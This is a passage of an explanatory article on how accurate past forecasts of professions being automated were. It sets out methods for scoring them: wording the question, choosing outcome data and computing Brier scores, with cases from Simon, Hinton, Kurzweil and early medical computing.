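# How accurate were past forecasts that professions would soon be automated?

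## What it means to forecast the automation of a profession

A forecast about the automation of a profession is a prediction that machines will take over, by some date, work that employers or clients pay trained people to do. Doctors, engineers and AI researchers have made such forecasts about physicians, drivers, translators, lawyers and others for more than sixty years. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked, but many forecasters never wrote down what would count as being right. "Computers will replace translators" might mean that a computer can translate as well as a person, that clients have switched to the computer, or that fewer people earn a living by translating. Years can separate these events, and some may never happen, so the same forecast can be right under one interpretation and wrong under another.

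### Tasks and occupations

Economists who study automation mostly look at tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is a piece of work with an output, such as performing a calculation or moving an object, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. Many of these tasks are themselves bundles of smaller tasks. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee note that preparing a client's tax return, which O*NET lists as one task, includes gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing, talking to the client and authorising the submission. They used a language model to split the whole database in this way, which produced 99,157 subtasks.

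Software that computes taxable income perfectly has automated one of a tax preparer's tasks. Anyone who predicts the end of tax preparers on that basis is assuming that their other tasks will also be automated, or that nobody will pay a person to do what remains. Sometimes that assumption is correct. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed methods for predicting automation, cites secretaries and software engineers, whose tasks technology has changed dramatically without automating either occupation as a whole. Epoch AI also distinguishes full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker faster, and from deskilling, which lets someone with less training do the task. A forecaster who writes only that AI will automate bookkeeping could mean any of the three.

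Estimates of the share of jobs that automation threatens depend heavily on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within each job. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several such estimates for the United States. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University classified whole occupations as automatable or not and estimated 47 percent. Economists working for the OECD applied similar techniques to data on the tasks within each job and estimated 9 percent.

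### Capability, adoption and displacement

One forecast can have very different meanings, as an invented profession shows. Suppose customs offices employ 10,000 licensed readers of manifests, the lists of what ships carry. A reader checks each manifest for errors and signs of smuggling, telephones the shipper about anything odd, and signs a decision to release the cargo or open it. Each manifest takes 24 minutes, 16 of them spent reading, so a reader completes 20 in an eight-hour day. An engineer forecasts that software will take over from manifest readers within ten years.

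Read as a **capability claim**, the forecast is that a machine will be able to do some task or job as well as people do. In the ninth year, researchers give the software and a panel of licensed readers the same thousand old manifests, and the software catches more of the smuggled cargo. The engineer was right, at least about the task of reading. (The software does not telephone anyone.)

An **adoption claim** is a forecast that employers or clients will use the machine for that work. Here the law requires a licensed person to read every manifest, and the legislature does not change it until the twelfth year. At the ten-year deadline, almost no port uses the software. The forecast is false as an adoption claim, though it missed by only a few years.

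A **displacement claim** is a forecast that fewer people will have jobs in the profession as a result of automation. Once the ports install the software, a manifest takes the reader 8 minutes instead of 24, and a reader gets through 60 a day. At the old volume of 200,000 manifests a day, the customs offices would need about 3,300 readers. But because checking a cargo now takes a third of the labour, the offices decide to check nearly all the ships instead of only some. The volume rises to 660,000 manifests a day, which takes 11,000 readers, more than the 10,000 needed before the software. The displacement claim is false at the deadline and still false years later. If the volume had only doubled, about 6,700 readers would have been enough, and the engineer could have claimed a late success. Whether the claim comes true therefore depends on how many manifests the customs offices want read,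 as well as on the software.

Lee (2026), in *Position*, makes much the same distinctions for AI in general, between which tasks a system can perform at a given quality and cost, which it performs in practice, and what then happens to employment and pay. As Lee puts it, "capability does not imply adoption". Lee also asks forecasters to specify the level at which they are predicting, because an answer for a whole occupation can hide opposite answers within it. For example, Dominski and colleagues analysed US employment data up to June 2026 and found that, over three years, occupations where AI's abilities grew more did not lose employment relative to the others, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the increase. These data therefore contradict a claim that workers in exposed occupations as a whole were displaced, but are consistent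 with the same claim about young workers. The three economists do not claim that their estimates settle whether AI caused the drop.

*The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on planning university courses, lists exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement as terms that people often confuse. An occupation is exposed if it relies on abilities that AI is acquiring. Automation means that AI substitutes for people on particular tasks; augmentation means that it makes them more productive; and displacement is the net fall in demand for labour after both effects. A claim about exposure is therefore only a claim about AI's capabilities, but a newspaper reader who learns that an occupation is "80 percent exposed" will probably take it as a claim about displacement.

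Even capability claims depend on the conditions of the test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which thousands of workers evaluated AI's performance on tasks from the labour market, gave the models the information each task required. In an office, somebody has to find that information first. The paper stresses that its results document capability, not adoption. Epoch AI objects more broadly to forecasts of what one could automate "in principle", ignoring cost, regulation and the reorganisation of work, because such forecasts are hard to falsify. A lack of adoption would not disprove them.

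### Horizon, resolution and calibration

The **horizon** of a forecast is the time between making it and the date by which the event is supposed to happen. The engineer's forecast had a horizon of ten years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that studied the forecasting website Metaculus, defined the term slightly differently, as the time from the day a question closed to the day it resolved. A forecast in an old magazine interview has no closing day, so its horizon has to be measured from when the forecaster spoke.

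**Resolution** is the ruling on whether a forecast came true, by criteria fixed in advance. The engineer fixed none, so the forecast above has three results. A more specific forecast would have left little to argue about, such as "On the tenth anniversary of this forecast, customs offices will employ fewer than 10,000 licensed manifest readers, by their own payroll count." When a forecaster sets no criteria, a later judge has to write them knowing how things turned out, and has some room to be generous or harsh.

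**Calibration** is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the example of a person who rates each of a set of statements 80 percent likely to be true. The person is well calibrated if 80 percent of them turn out true, overconfident if only 70 percent do, and underconfident if 95 percent do. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because someone who gives events a 70 percent chance expects to be wrong three times in ten, so judging calibration requires many forecasts.

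A forecaster who calls something 100 percent certain and is wrong once can never be calibrated at that level, however many later certainties come true. This matters for professions because many of the well-known forecasts gave no probability and instead used words like "obviously" or "never", which are hard to read as anything much short of certainty.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks that psychologists had studied. Weather forecasters were a notable exception, and the researchers suggest that years of daily practice with probabilities may explain it. Nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting the end of a profession, because the outcome may not be known for a decade or more.

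### Too early and too late, overconfident and underconfident

A forecast can be wrong in its date, its stated probability, or both. It is **too early** if the forecast date came before the event and **too late** if it came after. It is **overconfident** if the stated probability was more extreme than the results justify and **underconfident** if it was less extreme.

In the earlier example of the manifest readers, software first matched them in the ninth year. A professor who was certain this would never happen and an entrepreneur who was certain it would happen within five years were both overconfident, though the professor's forecast was too late and the entrepreneur's too early. A third person gave even odds that it would happen within five years. That guess was also too early, by about four years, but one miss at even odds is no sign of overconfidence. Someone who answers a hundred such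 questions with 60 percent confidence and gets 95 of them right is underconfident.

Popular usage confuses how certain a forecaster is with how soon they expect automation. People call forecasters overconfident for expecting too much of machines and underconfident for expecting too little. A typical headline is The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, about the AI researcher who in 2016 expected software to outdo radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. Hinton also called the outcome obvious, so the word fits his stated certainty too. But the same usage would label a flat "never" underconfident, even though it expresses certainty. Here "overconfident" and "underconfident" refer only to stated certainty, and "too early" and "too late" only to dates.

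In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy identify three meanings of the term in psychological research: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Only the last applies to forecasts.

Medical statisticians already measure the two errors separately. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes how to check a formula that predicts patients' risk of a disease. One test is whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. Another is whether they are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. A formula for coronary artery disease failed both tests when it was tried on nearly 4,900 patients in Innsbruck.

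How to correct for a bad record depends on the kind of error. If past forecasts predicted automation too early, the natural correction is to add some years to the next one. If they were overconfident, with some dates too early and others too late, the correction is to widen the range of dates without moving its middle. The Brier score, a common formula for grading probabilities, does not by itself show which correction a forecaster needs.

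### Why the record matters

People have chosen careers based on these forecasts. A physician writing in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton spoke, knows at least a few people who went into other work because of predictions that radiology was ending. A medical student cannot wait to see whether such a prediction comes true, because in the United States the specialist training alone often takes five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed about 3,800 American college students, recruited from an opt-in online panel, and 16 percent said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. Forty-seven percent of all students surveyed, and 70 percent of those studying technology, had given a change at least a fair amount of thought, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). These students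 need a displacement claim that covers some decades, but much of what they read is a capability claim about this year's software.

Governments also use these forecasts to plan training and support for workers. Epoch AI wants better forecasts partly because governments may have to help people move between occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* describes the present as a window of several years in which workers, firms and governments can prepare. The American Action Forum, reviewing estimates that ranged from 9 to 47 percent, advised policymakers to be cautious about acting on any of them. Workers lose out when a programme retrains them out of an occupation that then grows, or when it starts after the jobs have gone.

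The record of past forecasts also comes up in arguments about transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this roughly as AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. More specifically, Karnofsky would count AI that could do the tasks behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, instead defines it by growth in total-factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of at least three to five times the historical average.

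Those two versions differ in whether AI must be in use or merely capable. AI could meet Karnofsky's wage test while sitting idle in a laboratory, but productivity does not grow until firms use it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a much smaller change, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences.

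Anyone who judges a forecast of transformative AI by past forecasts has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases whose success rate they use to judge the new one. The odds depend on which set they choose. They could use forecasts that a profession would disappear or forecasts of when a machine would pass a particular test, though neither set includes forecasts of an industrial revolution.

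People who doubt that transformative AI is near cite professions that outlived their predicted end, while people who expect it soon cite abilities that arrived years before forecasters thought they would. Some people draw neither conclusion. The blog post *AI has yet to take over radiology* (2022) quotes Dan Elton, who thought medical AI was badly overhyped but said this did not change his expectations about far more powerful AI. Herpfer, whom Fortune interviewed about radiology, thinks its lesson extends to other jobs, including accountancy, but only as long as AI does not reach general intelligence, which is the case forecasters of transformative AI disagree about.

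## How to score an old prediction, step by step

Scoring old predictions takes four steps: collecting the predictions, turning each one into a yes-or-no question, choosing the data that will answer it, and computing a score. The last step is simple arithmetic. Most of the disagreement about how well past forecasters did comes from the first three.

### Step 1: collect the predictions

The easiest way to collect predictions is to look for famous failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is a fairly careful example. It lists 23 people who put a date on an achievement in AI or automation between 1950 and 2025 and were wrong, with one prediction per person and a source for each verdict. To qualify, a prediction had to come from a notable person, be falsifiable, have a deadline that passed by August 28, 2026, and have failed. The list's success rate is therefore zero, and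 it would be zero whether these people had made 30 dated predictions or 3,000. Keenable acknowledges this, describing the list as a curated sample and not a census.

Such a list can't show whether predictions tend to be too early or too late. Although 22 of the 23 predictions were too early, the rule that a prediction's deadline must have passed mostly excludes predictions that were too late. Suppose someone wrote in 2010 that a machine would first do some job in 2060, and a machine did it in 2020. That forecast was 40 years too late, but it doesn't qualify because its deadline hasn't passed. The only too-late entry is from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not play competent chess and then lost to an MIT program in 1967.

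It is also doubtful that several of the 23 were failures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the single year he thought most likely, and a forecaster can expect to miss that year more often than not. Mark Zuckerberg described a goal rather than a forecast. Marvin Minsky disputed the magazine quotation used as his entry in the list. Keenable flags all of these but still counts them among the 23. For its verdict on Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast, Keenable relied on another catalogue of failed AI predictions.

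The alternative is to choose the forecasters first, for some reason unrelated to their accuracy, and then score everything they predicted. Karnofsky asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to do this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Arb gathered 475 files of their nonfiction books, essays and interviews, about a third of their total nonfiction, and searched them for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand. Contractors helped mark hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and grade their difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones.

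Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column below shows the success rate, recalculated from those counts with every doubtful case treated as a miss.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without doubtful cases | Success rate with doubtful cases as misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
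| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov did better on purely technological predictions, with 11 right and 4 wrong. Heinlein did much worse on difficult ones, with 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky thought the overall record was "fine". *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) describes the writers similarly, saying they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

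The software engineer Dan Luu much more harshly scored a different group, futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Luu marked their predictions as written, with no credit for coming close, and left out predictions that were not yet due or that said something "may" happen, since the latter can't be proved false. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right in the part of one book that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon, the best of the futurists specific enough to score, got 10 percent. Luu also looked at a few forecasters remembered for being good, but admitted that picking them from memory introduces bias. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 bets out of 23. Caplan mostly takes the safe side of other people's rash bets, so even a perfect record does not show that he can foresee big changes.

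Luu scored the predictions of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as 7 percent correct, while Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent. To support the higher figure, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis said that 115 of 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Both men had an interest in a high score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, they had founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training in exponential technologies and depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision. Luu found the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood at the time, and judged 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with some borderline cases included. The two percentages are not directly comparable because Luu did not mark the same 147 predictions, but that list was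 the evidence Diamandis offered for the 86 percent.

Ratings by outside volunteers fell between the two. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 project by Stuart Armstrong on the discussion site LessWrong, nine people rated statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Armstrong had split into 172 pieces. Each rater got the statements in a different random order. For the predictions about 2009, verdicts of "true" or "weakly true" were about as common as "false" or "weakly false". In a 2020 follow-up on the predictions about 2019, "false" and "weakly false" verdicts outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one.

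Luu and Karnofsky disagree about how to read even these ratings. Karnofsky cites the follow-up as finding 52 percent of the 2019 predictions flatly false, and Luu says Karnofsky also read it as finding 12 percent true. Both percentages pool all the individual ratings. Luu objects that raters chose which predictions to skip, so some predictions counted many more times than others. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction on the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of the 105 predictions, 3 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

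The objection about skipped items is a good one, but averaging also distorts the results, because the average moves towards the middle of the scale whenever raters disagree. Luu's method cuts the "true" share from 12 to 3 percent and the "false" share from 52 to 30 percent. Kurzweil scores badly either way, with about four false predictions for each true one by the first method and about eleven by the second.

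Luu has two main complaints about the Arb scores. First, Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses along with ambiguous cases, though "a near miss is still a miss". Second, Arb marked as correct some statements that Luu would not call predictions, such as a remark that people "may well" use computers to the fullest for creative work. The table shows that counting every doubtful case as a miss would lower Asimov's score by nine percentage points and Heinlein's by three. Luu agrees that all three writers would still score well above the futurists. The effect of the second complaint is harder to measure, since someone would have to go through the whole spreadsheet again.

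Karnofsky says there is no clear benchmark for a good success rate, because it depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu agrees that difficulty matters and criticizes Kurzweil on this point, because his correct predictions tended to be dull ones, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. A forecast that is off by two years may be almost as useful as a correct one to someone choosing a career, but someone who bet on the date would lose, so it makes sense to publish both the strict and the lenient count.

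Scorers can disagree about how many predictions a text contains. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one participant noted that Armstrong and Kurzweil divided the same passages differently. If a sentence makes four claims and three come true, it counts as one failure when scored whole, but as three successes out of four when split. Spicer had the same problem in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, when using language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. One model listed between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. A more consistent model listed 15, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of Arb's predictions matched predictions on the model's list, and seven of those ten got the same mark.

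A reader of *Kurzweil's predictions*, another LessWrong post, suggested a way to check for generous marking. Some raters would judge the original prediction, for example that a technology will be ubiquitous, and others would judge its opposite, without knowing who wrote either. If 70 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second judged their version true, the total of 130 percent would show that the wording was vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

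One can still check whether a famous forecast came true and by how many years it missed. But a dozen forecasts that people remember because they failed cannot show how often such forecasts fail, and Arb's much larger collection contains few that resemble a dated claim about automation. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were difficult, purely technological and explicitly dated. Arb marked 11 of them right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous or near misses.

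### Step 2: word the question

After collecting a prediction, the scorer has to decide what it meant. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes sorting AI predictions into types before judging them. For a one-sentence prediction about work, it is usually enough to ask what the forecaster claimed, about whom, by when, and what would count as the prediction coming true.

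Probably the most quoted prediction of this kind comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. He wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

**By when?** Twenty years from 1965 is 1985, the deadline used in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in a catalogue of failed predictions. But The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates the same sentence to 1956, which would make the deadline 1976. *This week in The History of AI* credits it to a different book by Simon, *The New Science of Management Decision*, published in 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. Simon's forecast fails on all three dates, but the discrepancy would matter a great deal for a forecast with a five-year horizon. The remedy is to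 find the earliest printing and count from there.

**What did Simon claim?** The word "capable" shows that Simon was predicting what machines could do. He had explicitly separated capability from use in a 1960 essay. According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), that essay predicted the "technical capability" to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years, and added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them".

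Simon expected economics to determine how people would use computers. If they were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Simon also did not predict mass unemployment. The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed the 1965 book and warned that automation would cause serious unemployment in the long run. Simon (1966) replied in a letter, agreeing that machines had displaced workers from agriculture and manufacturing but denying that they had displaced workers from the labour market as a whole. Unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. The number of people with jobs in 1985 therefore does not prove Simon wrong.

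**About whom?** "Any work a man can do" covers every occupation, so the forecast is false if there was even one job that machines could not do in 1985. It includes physical work, although Simon had written in 1960 that replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further off than replacing the brain's problem-solving. The sentence leaves open whether a machine has to match an ordinary worker or the best one, and whether one machine has to do everything. AGIRecord calls the forecast wrong because no general-purpose machine could do arbitrary human work by 1985. That test is stricter than Simon's wording requires, because he wrote "machines" in the plural, which allows a different machine for each job.

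**What would count?** A fair version of the question might be, "By the end of 1985, had anyone demonstrated, for every occupation in the US census, a machine that could do the work as well as an ordinary member of that occupation?" This wording favors Simon because it allows a separate machine for each occupation, ignores cost, and does not require any employer to buy one. The answer is still no, because in 1985 no machine could drive a taxi across a city. When the most generous reasonable wording gives the same result as a strict one, the judge does not need to choose between them.

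The score for many forecasts depends on how one reads their wording. Langlois quotes another line from the 1960 essay, in which Simon said it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling within a decade. In 2002, Langlois thought that whether this had happened yet depended on what counts as "duplicating". Simon scored his own predictions generously. According to Langlois, he said in a 1994 magazine interview that all of them had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, and that this one was off only by a factor of four.

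A forecast's date can be as vague as its claim. Keenable's list includes a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about the "near future", which one judge might read as three years and another as fifteen. There is no correct answer, so the best a judge can do is write down two or three plausible deadlines before looking at the data and report the result for each. Even professional forecast scorers have to make judgment calls. AI Impacts acknowledges in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that some of its rulings were subjective.

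### Step 3: choose the outcome data

The data should measure what the forecaster claimed. For a capability claim, that means trials of the machine against people; for an adoption claim, the share of the work that machines do; and for a displacement claim, headcounts, supported by vacancies and wages. Keenable's entry on Hinton breaks this rule. Hinton forecast that software would outdo radiologists, but the entry bases its verdict on the fact that radiologists still have jobs, are in short supply, and use AI as an aid. Those facts concern displacement and adoption, and judging the forecast also requires data on how well the software reads scans.

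**Trial results** are the most direct evidence about capability, but they depend on which cases were used and who the software was compared with. Software that beats three tired generalists on hand-picked, clear images might not beat specialists on ordinary cases. The judge should decide in advance whether the machine has to match the average practitioner or the best, and whether one successful trial is enough or others have to repeat it.

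**The share of work done by machine** depends on which work is counted. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Keenable counts this as a miss because the assessment it cites put the public estimates of major companies at around 25 to 30 percent. That comparison is reasonable if the forecast was about code in general, but poor if it was about a few leading laboratories. The share also depends on whether one counts every line a machine wrote or only those kept in the finished product, because a machine can produce many lines that people throw away.

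Headcounts are the natural test of a displacement claim, but they change for many reasons. Suppose a profession grows from 10,000 to 10,500 people in ten years while total employment grows from 1,000,000 to 1,100,000. Its share of all jobs falls from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent. A forecast that fewer people would work in the profession was wrong, but a forecast that it would employ fewer people than it would have without the machine might be right. Nobody can observe how many people it would have employed without the machine, so an analyst has to estimate that number by comparing the profession with similar occupations that the machine did not affect. When forecasts cover hundreds of occupations, the analyst can use a regression, a statistical fit that relates each occupation's employment growth to its predicted risk.

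**Vacancies and wages** can show a change before headcounts do, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Both are noisy. One opening can appear on several job sites, which inflates the vacancy count. Average pay can rise even as demand for a profession falls, because firms have stopped hiring juniors, who earn the least.

Changes in how statisticians classify jobs can also look like changes in employment. The US government revised its Standard Occupational Classification in 2018, and its surveys adopted the new codes over the following years. The revision gave radiologists their own code; they had previously been counted in a catch-all category of physicians. It also merged two codes for software developers into one, and for a time the main survey of employment by occupation published developers and software testers as a single figure. Comparing the number of developers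 in 2018 with that combined figure in 2020 would wrongly count thousands of testers as new developers. To avoid such errors, the judge can combine codes so that the old and new totals cover the same jobs, or use a count from a professional body or licensing board that kept its definitions constant.

The pandemic is an even bigger problem, because it fell at the deadline of many five-year forecasts from 2015. US employers cut more than 20 million jobs in April 2020, almost none of them because of automation. A forecast that an occupation would shrink by 2020 might therefore look right only because of the pandemic. Moving the endpoint to 2021 does not fully solve this, since the same employment survey pools three years of responses, and even its 2022 figures include answers from 2020. A better approach is to compare the occupation with others that suffered similar closures, and to calculate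 the change both up to 2019 and up to a year well after the recovery. If the two results disagree, the data do not support a firm ruling.

### Step 4: compute the score

With the question answered, the outcome becomes a number: 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. The **Brier score**, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that outcome. For a single forecast with probability *p* and outcome *o*, it is (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every number here.)

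Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster correctly believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so, they score 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it does not, for an average of 0.21 over many such events. Exaggerating to 90 percent or retreating to a cautious 50 percent would worsen the average to 0.25.

Hardly any old forecasts about professions included a probability. Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for such predictions, which is right if the aim is a single objective number. But a judge can calculate the score under several readings of the forecaster's words. Suppose someone said flatly that a machine would do a certain job "within five years", and it did not. If those words meant 90 percent, the penalty for the miss is 0.9² = 0.81. If they meant 70 percent, it is 0.7² = 0.49. The next table shows the penalty for a range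 of readings. The last column gives the average score for a person who made ten such forecasts, of which three came true.

| Probability the judge assigns | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average for ten forecasts, three right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

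The 0.57 in the fourth row is the average score of ten forecasts made at 90 percent. The three that came true score 0.01 each and the seven that failed score 0.81 each, for a total of 5.70. That average is more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time. If the same person had said 30 percent each time, the actual success rate, the score would have been 0.21. The other 0.36 is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals the square of the gap between 90 and 30 percent.

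A judge who does not know what probability the forecaster had in mind cannot say how overconfident the forecaster was, and should give a range of scores. For example, if the words suggest a probability of 70 to 90 percent, the score is between 0.37 and 0.57. The number of predictions that came true, three out of ten, is the same under any reading.

A Brier score can depend heavily on how confident we assume the forecaster was. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95 percent confident and called them grossly overconfident. On that reading, their Brier score is between 0.45 and 0.50. If they meant only that each forecast was about as likely as not, it is 0.25. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident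 but does not think this shows they had no foresight, since getting nearly half of a set of interesting predictions right might be quite good. The Brier score cannot settle that disagreement because it doesn't account for how hard the questions were. To account for difficulty, we need to compare the score with another forecaster's on the same questions, or at least with that of a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

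#### Forecasts that are not yet due

Some forecasts have deadlines that haven't passed yet. Leaving them all out loses information, but including only those with a known result makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. This is because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026, but it cannot fail until 2040.

One solution is to work out what the forecast implied for today. Suppose a forecaster gave a median of ten years, meaning an even chance that the event would happen by then, and five and a half years have passed. If the chance is the same in each year that the event has not yet happened, the probability that it happens within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). This gives 50 percent after ten years, 75 percent after twenty, and 31.7 percent after five and a half. If the event has not happened after five and a half years, the forecaster scores 0.317², or about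 0.10. If it has, the score is 0.683², or about 0.47.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk. It implies a chance of about 7 percent in the first year, which is plausible if the event depends on a sudden breakthrough but much less so if it needs clinical trials and a change in the law first. A forecaster of the second kind of event might have given it only 5 percent by the same date, still with a median of ten years. The score would then be almost zero if the event had not happened by that date and 0.90 if it had. When a forecaster gave only a median, the judge should try both assumptions, just as for a missing probability.

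Averages over many forecasts by the same person can also mislead, because those forecasts often fail for the same reason. Luu traces many of Kurzweil's misses to the idea that exponential growth would continue in nearly every field. Fifty-five failures that share one mistaken premise are strong evidence against the premise, but much weaker evidence about the forecaster's judgment than 55 unrelated failures would be.

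The error in years belongs in a separate column, because the Brier score does not measure it. It is the forecast date minus the date of the event, so a negative number means the forecast was too early. If the event has not happened yet, the judge can record only a minimum error. Machines still cannot do every kind of work that people do, so Simon's forecast of 1985 was too early by at least 41 years.

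## Physicians: predictions from the 1960s to the 2010s

In 1962 Vladimir Zworykin, an engineer best known for his work on television, published an account of an imaginary visit to a family doctor in 2012. The visit still involved a doctor, along with a central diagnostic computer and an electronic record that followed each patient for life. *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* (Ackerman, 2000) explains that Zworykin expected the computer to save doctors enough time to go back to caring for the whole patient. In 1960 he had complained about "the misconception that we were trying to replace the doctor" (quoted in *Digital Futures Past*, Greene and Lea, 2019).

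This 50-year forecast about capability and adoption had mixed results. Electronic records overtook paper in the United States roughly on schedule. But Greene and Lea report that these records increased the time clinicians spend on documentation and became a leading source of burnout, the opposite of what Zworykin wanted from computers. The diagnostic computer was not part of an ordinary visit in 2012. Zworykin also badly underestimated the amount of data. In 1960 he thought 10¹³ bits would hold the medical records of everyone on Earth, which is about 3,300 bits, or some 400 letters of text, for each of the three billion people then alive. One PET scan can take up 10⁸ bits.

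Lee Lusted, a radar engineer turned radiologist, also wrote an essay in 1962 as if looking back from 2012. November (2012) reprints parts of it in *The Other 2012 Prophecy*. Lusted was right that doctors would look around inside the body with flexible fibre-optic tubes. He was wrong that they could replace nearly any organ with a compact artificial one, and that by 2000 people would be used to having most of their checkups at home, over a link to a medical centre. Lusted chaired a National Institutes of Health committee that could direct federal money towards these goals, so, as November points out, the predictions did not fail for lack of effort or resources.

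Experiments gave the optimism some support. Greene and Lea describe a Cornell team that fed data on blood diseases into an IBM 704 in the late 1950s and obtained groups of symptoms that largely matched the textbooks. By 1969 the team had conceded that it could promise no more than that, even in one of the easier branches of medicine. Automatic reading of electrocardiograms did succeed, and is now so common that hardly anyone thinks of it as computer diagnosis.

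### A forecaster marks his own prediction

In December 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that he expected computers to have their main effect by 2000 through "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician" (Schwartz 1970, *Medicine and the Computer*). In 1987 he and two computer scientists from MIT restated the forecast in the same journal as a prediction that computers would act as "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits 1987, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*). The new version left out replacement, which made the forecast easier to meet.

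Even so, it was not going well. Few programs, if any, were working as consultants to physicians, and the three explained why.

Rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which advised on infections, stored expert knowledge as many separate if-then rules. For example, a rule might be to find the best treatment if the patient has an organism that needs treating. The program then looked for other rules that could establish whether such an organism was present, and checked the conditions of those rules in the same way. It accepted a conclusion when a numerical score passed a threshold.

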